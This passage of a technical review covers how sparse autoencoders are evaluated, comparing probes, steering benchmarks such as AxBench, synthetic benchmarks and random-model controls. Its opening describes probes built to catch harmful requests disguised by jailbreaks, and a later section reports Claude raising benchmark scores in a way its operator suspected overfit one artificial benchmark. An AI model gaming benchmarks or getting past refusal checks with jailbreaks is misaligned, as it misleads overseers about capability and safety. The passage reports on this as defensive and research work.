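In a 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported training probes to detect whether a user is asking a chat model for something harmful, even if the user disguises the request with a jailbreak (wording meant to get around the model's refusals). The data include harmless requests that look harmful, such as a question about how many words a dangerous instruction contains. The team trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks and harmless disguises that the probes had not seen.

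They expected sparse probes to do well on the new prompts. If a latent really stands for harmful intent, a probe that uses only this latent can't rely on accidental features of the training prompts. The results went the other way:

- Ordinary linear probes were almost perfect, including on the new kinds of prompts.
- No single latent could fit even the training data.
- Probes with about 20 latents fitted the training data and did well on similar prompts, but clearly worse on the new kinds.
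- Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

They also trained an ordinary linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation, and it too did significantly worse on the new prompts. The SAE had lost some of the information needed for the task, which helps explain the failure. Neither sparsity nor a poor choice of latents can be the reason this probe did worse, because it could use every dimension.

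The result doesn't settle whether the SAE's latents match the model's features. Smith and colleagues point out that the model may not represent harmful intent as one basic concept, in which case the SAE could be working as intended while the linear probe combines many concepts. The comparison also slightly favours the linear probes, because the team used SAEs to find and remove spurious formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts. It isn't fully independent of the study of 113 datasets either, since the two studies share two authors, Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, and both use layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B models and SAEs from the same family.

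### AxBench

The main evidence on steering comes from *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which shares four authors with *RAVEL*. *AxBench* uses 500 concepts taken from the written labels of latents in Gemma Scope SAEs, so each concept comes with a latent that is supposed to represent it. For each concept, a language model writes texts that contain it and texts that don't.

The detection half of the benchmark uses AUC to score how well a method tells texts with a concept from texts without it. Difference-in-means (DiffMean), which takes the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it as the concept's direction, had the highest average score, about 0.94. A linear probe scored almost the same, and asking a language model whether the concept is present scored about 0.93. The SAE latents averaged only about 0.70, but this rose to about 0.92 when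 Wu and colleagues chose the latent that best separated labelled training texts. Most of the gap therefore came from choosing latents without labelled texts, not from a lack of suitable latents. Counting words scored about 0.91, so these texts are not a demanding test.

In the steering half, the model answers ordinary instructions while a method pushes it towards the concept. GPT-4o mini rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three questions: does it contain the concept, does it follow the instruction, and is it fluent? The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings,

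score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

and it is 0 if any rating is 0. A later study that used the same scoring gives good examples. Asked how to say "good evening" in French, a model steered towards alcohol answered "Bonsoir" and added a warning about drinking. It got 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, so its score is 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. Asked what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, a model steered towards China described Beijing. It got 2 for the concept but 0 for the instruction, and therefore 0 overall.

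The table shows the average scores on the chat version of Gemma-2-9B.

| Method | How it steers | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Tells the model to include the concept | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | Learns an edit within a small subspace of the activation | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| ReFT-r1 | Learns one direction for the concept | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | Trains small additions to the model's weights | 0.602 | 0.580 |
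| DiffMean | Adds the difference between the two averages | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its label | Raises the latent | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, latent chosen by detection | Raises the latent | 0.186 | 0.143 |

In steering, prompting did far better than everything else, and SAEs scored below even DiffMean. Choosing latents by how well they detect the concept had helped a lot with detection but made no difference to steering.

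Prompting is a strong baseline partly because chat models learn to follow instructions in training. That doesn't matter to someone who only wants the model to talk about baseball. But for testing whether a latent represents a concept, DiffMean, which outperformed the SAE, is a more informative comparison than prompting because it also adds a single direction to the activation.

### Choosing latents by what they do

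In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) reply that *AxBench* steered with the wrong latents. The texts on which a latent fires show what it responds to, but they may be a poor guide to its effect on the output.

Arad and colleagues start by multiplying a latent's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn activations into predictions, which gives a list of the 20 tokens that the latent most promotes. The input score is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the latent that are also on this list. For the output score, they run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," with the latent turned up high, and look at the most likely next token from the list. With p for its probability, r for its rank and V for the size of the vocabulary, they compute

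(1 − r/V) × p

and subtract the same quantity for the run without steering.

High input scores occur mostly in the first half of the model and high output scores in the last third. Few latents score high on both. One latent in layer 8 fires on "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is close to zero. Weak steering with it had no effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school". Steering with a layer 22 latent that has an output score of 0.81 produced a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

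On *AxBench*, discarding latents with low output scores raised the average considerably:

| SAE steering on Gemma-2-9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Score in *AxBench* | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Arad and colleagues, all latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Arad and colleagues, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, which puts SAEs close to LoRA and, at layer 31, above ReFT-r1. But the filter accounts for only part of the improvement. It raised their own unfiltered score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31, and the rest comes from other differences between the two set-ups. The filter also removes some concepts along with latents, so it doesn't help with steering towards those concepts. The filtered average therefore covers fewer concepts than the scores for LoRA and prompting, and the remaining concepts may be easier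 for every method.

*From Input to Output* (2026) tried the same filter on layer 20 of the smaller Gemma-2-2B and found no gain. It lists several differences in procedure that could matter. Arad and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge instead of GPT-4o mini, chose their own instructions, and picked the steering strength by the ratio of concept words to perplexity (a measure of how unnatural the text is). In the retest, that rule gave 0.105, while *AxBench*'s rule gave 0.140 on the same generated texts. The rule is therefore unlikely to explain their higher unfiltered scores, and the judge and the instructions are more likely causes. The paper describes its result as consistent with a real gain on the 9B model.

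### Starting from concepts the SAE has

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) contest *AxBench* more directly in *Steering LLMs?*, claiming in the rest of the title that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines". They think much of the problem was the latents' labels, which language models had written, so they replace them with labels from people.

Their labels are the tags that users put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball" or "mlb" on the sports forum. They treat each latent as a classifier that predicts a tag whenever the latent fires on more than a certain share of a post's tokens. To measure the match, they count true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN) and compute

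2TP / (2TP + w × FP + FN), with w = [(1 − π₀) / π₀] × [π / (1 − π)]

where π is the share of posts with the tag and π₀ is a constant, set to 0.001. For a tag on 1% of posts, w is about 10, so one false alarm costs as much as ten misses. The formula therefore favours latents that fire on little besides the topic, even if they miss many posts about it. Jørgensen and Hansen then drop tags with fewer than 50 posts, drop latents with an output score below 0.001, and keep the 50 best matches.

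They steered the chat version of Gemma-2-9B at layers 17 and 32, after developing the method on layer 32 only. For each latent, they tried 20 strengths on 20 instructions and chose the strength by cross-validation. They say *AxBench* had used one strength for all latents.

In their graphs, SAE steering scored about 0.6 on several forums, about as high as LoRA in *AxBench* and roughly three to four times as high as the SAEs there. Prompting remained better, so the title is right about DiffMean, which scored 0.32 and 0.16, but not about prompting, the simplest baseline. On the concept rating alone, SAEs nearly caught up with prompting, so most of the remaining gap came from answers that were less fluent or followed the instruction less well. The method also did not steer Llama-3.1-8B well. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" to the model and consider it less useful in production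 than in research.

The three studies agree on the model and on the three ratings, but they differ in almost everything else.

| | Wu and colleagues | Arad and colleagues | Jørgensen and Hansen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 500 labels of latents | those of the 500 whose latents pass the filter | up to 50 tags per forum that match a latent well |
| Latent used | the one with the label | the one with the label | the one that best matches the tag |
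| Judge | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o mini |
| Other methods run on the same concepts | all | none | prompting |

Prompting also scored higher on the Stack Exchange tags than on the original labels, perhaps because the tags are simpler. LoRA might have improved too, but Jørgensen and Hansen compared their SAEs with its old score, so their claim that the SAEs nearly match LoRA is uncertain. The improvement over *AxBench*'s SAEs is better supported. When they tested 100 random latents with the original labels in their own set-up, they got roughly the same low scores as *AxBench*, so neither the judge nor the choice of steering strength can explain the whole gain.

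The replies differ on why SAE steering improved. Arad and colleagues credit the output score, but Jørgensen and Hansen got good results, only slightly worse, when they left it out and chose latents only by which posts made them fire. In *AxBench*, choosing latents by detection had not helped at all. One likely reason is that *AxBench* looked for the best latent for each of 500 given concepts, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the tags for which a very good latent existed. If so, some SAE latents steer the model well, but a person can't count on finding one for a particular concept.

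*A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) reports that steering with one well-chosen latent beats adding a difference of average activations, provided that the steering fades from token to token. Constant steering often made the model repeat a single word. *The Eiffel Tower Llama* describes using steering to make a model obsessed with the Eiffel Tower. This worked better than *AxBench* would suggest but less well than a plain instruction, and steering several Eiffel Tower latents at once helped little.

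An SAE's interpretability may partly predict how well it steers. Wang, Hu and colleagues trained 90 SAEs on three models to test this in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (2026). Jørgensen and Hansen summarise the result as some correlation between interpretability and steering performance, strongest for JumpReLU SAEs with a low L0. In their own tests, sparser SAEs steered no better than denser ones.

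### DeepMind's decision and the case for discovery

Smith and colleagues announced in their post that the DeepMind team would give SAE research lower priority. They say that their own probing results would not have been enough to change the team's priorities. They gave more weight to other groups' similar results for probing, unlearning and steering, and to how rarely SAEs had clearly beaten good baselines. If SAEs were a big step forward, they argue, it should not be this hard to find tasks on which they beat baselines. They speculate that the field had invested too much in SAEs, and the team chose to study other topics, such as how models change in training and how to interpret models built to deceive.

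The team did not abandon the method and later released *Gemma Scope 2*. They think future work should focus less on the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity and more on fixing known faults. They cite the Matryoshka SAE as an encouraging example. They also expect SAEs to remain useful for exploring failures that nobody yet understands.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) turn this last use into a general argument in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*. In probing, steering and unlearning, the concept is known in advance, so an SAE has to compete with strong alternatives, such as training a probe on examples of the concept or naming it in a prompt. In other tasks, the researcher is trying to find the concept, such as what makes people click on a headline or what a model is representing halfway through a poem. An SAE supplies a long list of candidates to search,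 whereas a probe can't be trained until someone has guessed the concept.

They give two main examples. In the first, led by Movva, researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of texts, selected the latents that best predicted an outcome such as clicks on a headline, and had a language model describe them. The resulting hypotheses were more often statistically significant than those from topic models, word counts or direct prompting, and human raters found them more helpful. In the second, Anthropic researchers used a close relative of SAEs to study how a model writes a rhyming couplet. At the end of the first line, they found an active feature for "rabbit", the word that would end the second. They then intervened on the model to confirm that it was planning ahead.

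This argument explains why tests with named concepts can underrate SAEs, and the headline study is valuable because it compares the SAE with other ways of generating hypotheses. However, successes and failures don't divide as neatly between unknown and known concepts as Peng and colleagues suggest. Kantamneni and colleagues didn't know beforehand that final periods distinguished the AI-written texts. They found this with the SAE, but also with logistic regression. Peng and colleagues also allow that SAEs may yet do well with known concepts, and cite the steering results of Arad and colleagues.

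A latent also doesn't need to be as accurate for discovery as for detection. A latent for protests that misses half of the headlines about protests would make a poor detector, but a researcher could still use it to form the hypothesis that protests attract clicks. The researcher can then label the headlines directly to test this, without using the latent again. This check catches false hypotheses, but it can't reveal a concept for which the SAE has no latent, so a count of confirmed discoveries would not show how many the method had missed.

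## Synthetic data and board games, where the true features are known

Counting the features an SAE has missed requires a list of the features it could have found. Nobody has such a list for an ordinary language model, so some researchers have built test cases that come with one. Some train SAEs on a model of a board game, where the position on the board suggests what the model should represent. The network is real, but the list of features is the researchers' guess. Others make artificial activations by adding up known feature directions, which gives them a complete and correct list, although no network computed or uses those activations.

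### Board positions as an answer key

In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used two small transformers, one trained on 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million random games of Othello. The transcripts list only the moves, as in "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3", but the chess model predicts a legal next move 99.8% of the time, and linear probes can read the position from its activations almost perfectly. The position therefore serves as an answer key of 768 yes-or-no facts for chess (12 kinds of piece on 64 squares) and 128 for Othello.

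They trained more than 500 SAEs per game and scored them on coverage and board reconstruction. For coverage, they found the latent whose firing best predicted each fact, such as "there is a knight on f3", and averaged the F1 scores of these latents. For board reconstruction, they kept every latent that predicted some fact with at least 95% precision. They counted a fact as true whenever one of its latents fired, and compared the resulting board with the real one.

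| | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Best SAE | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Best SAE on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

Reconstruction is much higher than coverage because many latents represent combinations of pieces, such as a white pawn on e4 together with a white knight on f3. If 100 positions have a knight on f3 and such a latent fires in 40 of them and nowhere else, its precision as a detector of the knight is perfect, but its F1 score is only 0.57. Together, a few latents like this can still identify the knight in all 100 positions. So the SAEs kept most of the information about the board but often did not give each piece its own latent.

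The new scores were also higher for SAEs with 8,192 latents than for those with 4,096, although the two sizes looked equally good on the older measures, loss recovered and L0.

Scores can easily mislead even when the true features are known. Karvonen and colleagues left out pieces on their starting squares, because the move number alone is a good clue that a piece hasn't moved yet. When they included these pieces, the reconstruction score of an SAE at layer 1 rose from 0.01 to 0.52, although that layer holds very little information about the board. The best coverage for whether the player to move still has a queen was 0.96 on the trained model and 0.93 on the model with random weights, so a high score on this feature is not evidence that the model learned anything.

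The key can also contain facts that the model doesn't represent. Linear probes reached only 0.68 for whether the player has a fork (a simultaneous attack on several pieces), so the SAE may lack a good latent for forks because the model doesn't represent them well. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the facts themselves and that the scores apply only to these two games.

### A supervised dictionary for one task

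Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, stayed with ordinary language but chose a task that earlier work had analysed in detail. This was IOI, the task with Mary and John that MIB also uses, in GPT-2 small. They described each sentence by three attributes: the name that occurs once (the right answer), the name that occurs twice, and which of the two comes first. For each value of an attribute they computed a direction, for example

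direction for "Mary" = average activation when Mary is the answer − average activation over all sentences

The average activation plus three such directions should approximate any activation in the task. To change Mary to Anna, one subtracts the direction for Mary and adds the direction for Anna. Such edits gave the same prediction as swapping in real activations more than 80% of the time. This is good evidence that the three attributes capture most of the information the model uses in this task.

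Makelov and colleagues then tested the SAEs on the same edits. For each sentence, a search chose which latents to remove and add to bring the activation as close as possible to the target, so a latent did not have to represent the same attribute in every sentence. Edits using SAEs trained only on sentences from the task could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the answer, but they required more changes than edits using the supervised dictionary. With SAEs trained on general web text, the edits often required 32 or more latents and sometimes replaced nearly the whole reconstruction. Many latents in both groups of SAEs had clear meanings in terms of names and positions, but this did not make them good for control. The SAEs might have done better with more tuning, which the researchers did not attempt.

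Because Makelov and colleagues knew which directions mattered, they could also see how the SAEs failed. At one attention head, the name that occurs once and the name that occurs twice affect the output about equally, but the SAEs learned clear latents for many of the names that occur once and few of those that occur twice. The directions for the names that occur once are slightly longer, and when the researchers shrank them in the activations, the SAEs found more of the repeated names. They call this effect feature occlusion, and it follows from the training objective, because a feature's contribution to the reconstruction error depends on its size and not on how much the model relies on it.

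The SAEs had the opposite problem with the order of the names. It has only two values, but they spread it over ten or more latents with no clear meaning. In a toy version with two clusters of points, an SAE with many latents reached a lower loss than an ideal SAE with two latents, even with unlimited data.

This method requires someone to understand the task without the SAE's help, and it covers only one task in one small model. The three attributes may also be only one of several good descriptions of what the model does, and Makelov and colleagues warn that an SAE could then be judged by the wrong standard.

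### How SynthSAEBench makes an activation

With artificial data there is no doubt about the right description. Earlier experiments of this kind often had fewer than ten features, and each paper used its own set-up. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, offer a standard model with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Each feature is a fixed direction of length one. The program makes one activation as follows:

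1. It draws a random number for each feature from a bell curve, with mild correlations between features. A feature fires if its number is above a threshold, which sets how often that happens. The target rates range from 40% for the most common feature to 0.05% for the rarest.
2. It gives each firing feature a strength, typically between 4 and 5.
3. It applies a hierarchy. Of the features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees, in which each parent has four children and the lowest level is three steps below the root. A child can fire only if its parent does, at most one of the four siblings can fire, and a child's strength rises and falls with its parent's.
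4. It multiplies each direction by its strength and adds everything up, along with a constant vector.

With dᵢ for the directions, cᵢ for the strengths (mostly zero) and b for the constant vector, the activation is

x = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + c₁₆₃₈₄d₁₆₃₈₄ + b

and about 34 features are active on average. A tree might stand for animals, with dogs and birds below them and golden retrievers below dogs. A golden retriever is always a dog, and a dog is never a bird. This is the kind of structure that leads to feature absorption.

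The feature directions cannot all be perpendicular, and a feature's overlap with its nearest neighbour averages about 0.15, where 1 would mean the same direction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap about this much in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. They recommend SAEs with 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features in the synthetic data, because they expect real language models to have more features than any SAE has latents.

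### Scoring directions and firing

The benchmark's two main scores compare an SAE's latents with the true features. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) concerns directions. A matching procedure pairs each latent with a different feature so that the total overlap is as large as possible, and the MCC is the average overlap of the pairs, ignoring signs. The F1 score concerns firing. For each latent and the feature closest to it in direction,

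F1 = 2 × (times both fire) / (times the feature fires + times the latent fires)

and the benchmark averages this over the latents.

For example, take three perpendicular features: "starts with S" at (1, 0, 0), the word "short" at (0, 1, 0) and "French text" at (0, 0, 1). Suppose an SAE has latent A at (1, 0, 0), latent B at (0.6, 0.8, 0) and latent C at (0, 0, 1). The best matching pairs A with "starts with S", B with "short" and C with "French text". The overlaps are 1, 0.8 and 1, so the MCC is 0.93. Over 1,000 activations, the firing might look like this:

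| Latent | Closest feature | Feature fires | Latent fires | Both fire | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "starts with S" | 100 | 80 | 80 | 0.89 |
| B | "short" | 20 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 |
| C | "French text" | 50 | 60 | 40 | 0.73 |

The average F1 is 0.87. Latent A misses the 20 cases of "short" because latent B has absorbed them. This absorption lowers A's F1 score and tilts B's direction. Latent C has exactly the right direction but often fires at the wrong time, and only the F1 score reflects this error.

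With 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, even a random direction will usually have an overlap of about 0.15 with one of them, so a realistic floor for MCC is above zero.

### Which designs recovered the features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five designs at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five runs per setting. Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and the best F1 score, which peaked at about 0.88, even though they reconstructed the activations poorly. BatchTopK and JumpReLU performed about equally well. For most designs, the five runs scored almost identically, so the benchmark can detect much smaller differences than tests on language models can.

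The fifth design, the matching pursuit SAE, had the best reconstruction but poor F1 and MCC scores. It picks latents one at a time, finding the one that best fits the activation, subtracting its contribution, and repeating the search on what is left. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso squeezed the features into fewer dimensions, the other designs reconstructed the activations less well. Matching pursuit reconstructed them better, but its F1 and MCC scores fell, apparently because it was using accidental overlaps between directions to reduce the error. On a real language model, the better reconstruction would have looked like progress, because F1 and MCC can't be calculated without knowing the true features.

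The Matryoshka result agrees with *SAEBench*, where the same design led on most of the concept tests despite its weaker reconstruction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso count this as evidence that their results carry over to language models. It is some evidence, but the agreement is partly due to how they designed the data. They included hierarchy because earlier work had found that it causes trouble for SAEs, and the Matryoshka design is meant to deal with that trouble. Its lead mostly survived changes to the correlations, firing rates and tree depth, although plain ReLU SAEs had the best MCC when feature strengths varied widely. A comparison on data without hierarchy would better test whether the lead depends on it.

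Linear probes trained with labels on the 4,096 most common features reached an average F1 score of 0.974. The activations therefore contain nearly all the information needed to tell when these features fire, in a form that a linear classifier can extract. The gap between the SAEs and these probes resembles the one that Kantamneni and colleagues found on language models, but here it can't be explained by concepts missing from the activations. Making the SAEs less sparse did not close the gap, because a higher L0 raised recall but lowered precision.

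Chanin has since used the same artificial features to check some of the metrics in *SAEBench* itself.

### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, ran a simpler experiment with no trees or correlations. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each activation from about 20 of them. Their SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so both settings matched the data. They counted a feature as recovered if its overlap with some latent's direction was more than 0.8.

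In one version, all 3,200 features fired equally often. TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered almost none (BatchTopK found 3) but still explained about 67% of the variance in the activations.

In the other version, the firing rates ranged from about 1 in 16 to 1 in 300,000. All four designs explained the same 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7% to 9%.

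Part of the mismatch arises because the SAEs recovered almost exclusively the most common features. With these firing rates, the most common 8% of features produce about 55% of all firings, and the most common 43% produce about 99%. An SAE that finds only the most common 8% can therefore explain about half of the variance. This makes TopK's result better than it sounds for studying typical activations, but it is still bad for finding a rare feature, such as a sign of deception that appears once in 100,000 tokens.

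Frequency can't explain the version with equal rates, where no feature is worth more than any other. There the reason is that 3,200 directions are a great many for a space of 100 dimensions. Take any activation and 3,200 random directions that have nothing to do with the true features. The best of them will typically have an overlap of about 0.34 with the activation, which accounts for 0.34², or about 12%, of its squared length. If each further pick also removed 12% of what was left, 20 picks would account for

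1 − 0.88²⁰ ≈ 0.92

of it. A dictionary with no correct entries could thus reconstruct the activations well, provided that something chose the right 20 entries each time. An SAE's encoder chooses less carefully than this, all at once and with a simple rule, but it has been trained for the purpose and the directions can adjust too. Korznikov and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, though they don't claim to have confirmed it, and they went on to test SAEs with random directions on real language models.

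TopK's success is harder to explain. Korznikov and colleagues think that its strict limit on active latents leaves less room for alternative solutions. But BatchTopK differs from it only in letting the number of active latents vary between activations, as the number of active features does in the synthetic data. Such a large gap from a small change suggests that the outcome depends heavily on training details, so the result is weak evidence that the other three designs couldn't have found the features under different settings.

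Korznikov and colleagues also trained the four designs on the *SynthSAEBench* data. They measured recovery as the average overlap between each true feature and its closest latent.

| Design | Variance explained, L0 of 20 | Recovery, L0 of 20 | Variance explained, L0 of 100 | Recovery, L0 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| JumpReLU | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| BatchTopK | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
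| Matryoshka | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.38 |

Here Matryoshka comes last, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found it best on the same data. Both results could be right, because the tests differed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test plain TopK, and they averaged MCC over 4,096 latents, so an SAE isn't penalized for features it has too few latents to represent. Korznikov and colleagues averaged over true features, and their SAEs must have been much wider, because 4,096 latents could not match 16,384 features that closely. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also changed the Matryoshka training to revive latents that had stopped firing. The ranking of designs evidently depends on such choices even when the true features are known.

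### If real features are not sparse directions

All this artificial data is built on the same assumption as SAEs, that an activation is a sum of a few fixed directions. Real language models may represent some concepts differently, for instance along a curve or a surface that no single direction captures. If so, an SAE's score on artificial data might be a poor predictor of its performance on a real model.

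Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that this makes a failure more informative. An SAE may do badly on a language model because the model's features are not directions. In *SynthSAEBench* the features are directions by construction, and still no SAE design recovered them perfectly. The failure must therefore come from the SAEs or their training, and there is little reason to expect the same SAEs to do better on a real model.

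This is a good answer about linearity, but it also assumes that the artificial data is no harder than real activations in other ways. Korznikov and colleagues argue that a more realistic set-up would only be harder. That is plausible for correlations but not for the number of dimensions. Their features are much more crowded than those in *SynthSAEBench*, with an overlap between nearest neighbours of about 0.36 instead of 0.15, and a real model has thousands of dimensions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso admit that nobody knows how to set the number of features, the correlations or the hierarchy realistically. Their case is stronger because linear probes did so well on the same data, which shows that the task was possible.

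A good score is much less informative, as Chanin found soon after the benchmark came out. *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* (2026) describes how he asked Anthropic's model Claude to raise the scores and left it to run experiments in a loop. Within about two days, Claude raised the best F1 score from 0.88 to 0.97, level with the linear probes, and the MCC from 0.78 to 0.84. One of its main changes, adapted from a 2010 paper that Chanin had not known, was an encoder that refines its choice of latents in several steps. A reader replied that his own group of Claude agents had reached an F1 score of 0.989 with a different method.

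Chanin could not show that the improvements helped on language models. The new encoder seemed to break at the setting that worked on the artificial data, and at weaker settings he couldn't tell its effect from noise. He suspects that Claude had partly fitted the SAE to this one artificial model, and he planned to build a set of models with different properties to test this.

The MCC also seems to have a limit that better encoders can't remove. Chanin trained a decoder with 4,096 directions to reconstruct the activations from the true feature strengths, and its MCC was only about 0.87. A dictionary this small can reduce its error by tilting its directions towards features it has no room for, so the training objective favours directions that differ from the true ones.

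Even a perfect score would not show whether an SAE can find the features that a model uses. No later layers process the synthetic activations, so their features can't affect an output, and tests such as RAVEL can't be run on them. Autointerp can't be used either, because the activations don't come from text. The board-game models do have later layers, but Karvonen and colleagues tested only whether latents match the position, not whether changing a latent changes the model's move.

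## Random and scrambled autoencoders as controls

A control here is a deliberately broken method. If it scores almost as well on a benchmark as a real method, a good score is little evidence that the real method works. But even a benchmark that gives the control a low score may rank working methods in the wrong order.

Such controls became familiar in research on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly determined a classifier's answer. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposed replacing a model's weights with random numbers and checking whether the explanation changes. For example, a gradient-based explanation of the function f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is the pair (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights changes the explanation. A method whose maps stay the same can't be explaining what the model learned. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that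 the outcome of this test depends on the data, so a failed control may reflect the chosen task as well as the method.

With SAEs, one can break either the language model or the autoencoder.

### Autoencoders on untrained language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained SAEs on four damaged versions of these models:

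- the model as it was before any training
- the trained model with random numbers in place of all its weights, matched to the mean and variance of each original weight matrix
- the same, except that the model keeps its trained embeddings (the vectors that first represent each token)
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of a token's embedding every time the token occurs

With fresh noise, a word gets a different vector each time it appears, so descriptions of the latents should be useless and the autointerp score should be at chance.

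A language model described 100 latents per SAE, and the fuzzing test measured how well it could judge whether marked tokens fit a description. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained model and the three versions with random weights overlapped. Only the version with fresh noise scored near chance. The detection test gave similar results, and the SAEs' reconstruction scores were often similar too. Training the SAEs on ten times more data made little difference on the two models where Heap and colleagues tried it.

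On the smallest Pythia models, the versions with random weights scored noticeably lower than the trained one, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. The result for the smallest models agrees with Bricken and colleagues, whose autointerp scores had clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

Individual latents show how a random model can score so well. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one latent at layer 12 fired on the word "trainers", whether it meant tennis coaches, medical simulators or running shoes. Another fired on "papers", including abrasive papers and a vehicle's licence papers. These latents are easy to describe, and the descriptions predict well where they fire, so a high autointerp score is correct. But the score can't be evidence that the language model learned anything, because this model was never trained.

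Heap and colleagues measured how far each latent depends on single words by the entropy of its activation over tokens,

entropy = −(sum over tokens of p × ln p)

where p is a token's share of the latent's total activation in the passages that activate it most. A latent that fires only on "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight different tokens has an entropy of ln 8, or about 2.1. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the versions with random weights it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. The trained model also had latents with both high entropy and high autointerp scores, which fire on many different words that one description still covers. These are the latents one would hope to find, and an average autointerp score doesn't separate them from latents for single words.

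A simple argument explains why a random network can leave so much for an SAE to find. Suppose the token embeddings are already sums of a few directions, x = Dz, where z is mostly zeros. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

which has the same sparse z with new directions WD. The nonlinear parts of a network spoil this exact result, but in toy experiments the output of a small random network still looked sparse, and sometimes sparser than its input. Heap and colleagues leave open whether random transformers mainly preserve sparse structure from the text or create some of their own. They also stress that SAEs may well capture more from a trained model than from a random one, and that average scores simply fail to show it.

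*What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?* (2026) found the same problem with SAEs for a transformer used in particle physics. The controls were an untrained copy of the transformer and the trained transformer's activations after each of the 128 coordinates was shuffled separately across tokens. Shuffling keeps each coordinate's distribution but destroys the relations between coordinates. Standard SAE metrics did not separate the trained model from either control. The study therefore compared individual latents with those of the controls, testing whether they had causal effects, matched known physical quantities and reappeared in other training runs.

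### SAEBench's own comparison

Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar check on layer 10 of Pythia-1B, using several *SAEBench* metrics. They trained one set of TopK SAEs with 16,000 latents on the finished model and another on the model before training. They left out the unlearning and feature absorption metrics, which rely on abilities an untrained model lacks.

On autointerp, the SAEs for the trained model scored only slightly higher. Karvonen and colleagues suggest they may have found a difference partly because they used detection, while Heap and colleagues mainly used fuzzing. That probably explains little, since Heap and colleagues also ran detection on Pythia-1B and again found similar scores. The two studies seem to agree that the gap is small.

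Scores on most of the metrics that use labelled concepts did differ between the trained and untrained models. The SAEs for the trained model did much better on k-sparse probing and SCR, the test that deletes latents for a misleading cue. Some of the probing gap comes from the language models themselves, because a probe on the full residual stream was 94% accurate on the trained model and 84% on the untrained one. Comparing SAE latents with single coordinates of the residual stream within the untrained model avoids this problem. The latents did about as well as the coordinates, or worse, so the SAE added nothing useful for these concepts.

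TPP deletes the latents for one class of text and compares how much accuracy different classifiers lose. Its score was higher for the untrained model than for the trained one. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this doesn't make TPP a bad metric. TPP measures changes in the accuracy of classifiers trained on one model, and the classifiers on the untrained model start from a much lower accuracy, so comparing scores across models can be misleading.

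The scores are hard to compare, but that doesn't explain why the untrained model scored higher. Its classifiers start with lower accuracy and so have less to lose, which should make its TPP lower. One possible explanation is that a classifier on an untrained model has to rely on a few telling words, such as "dentist" or "teeth". If each word has its own latent, deleting a few of those latents would remove most of the evidence for dentists without affecting the evidence for accountants. A trained model may spread the evidence over many more latents. If this explanation is right, TPP can give a model a higher score for having only simple features.

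### Autoencoders with frozen parts

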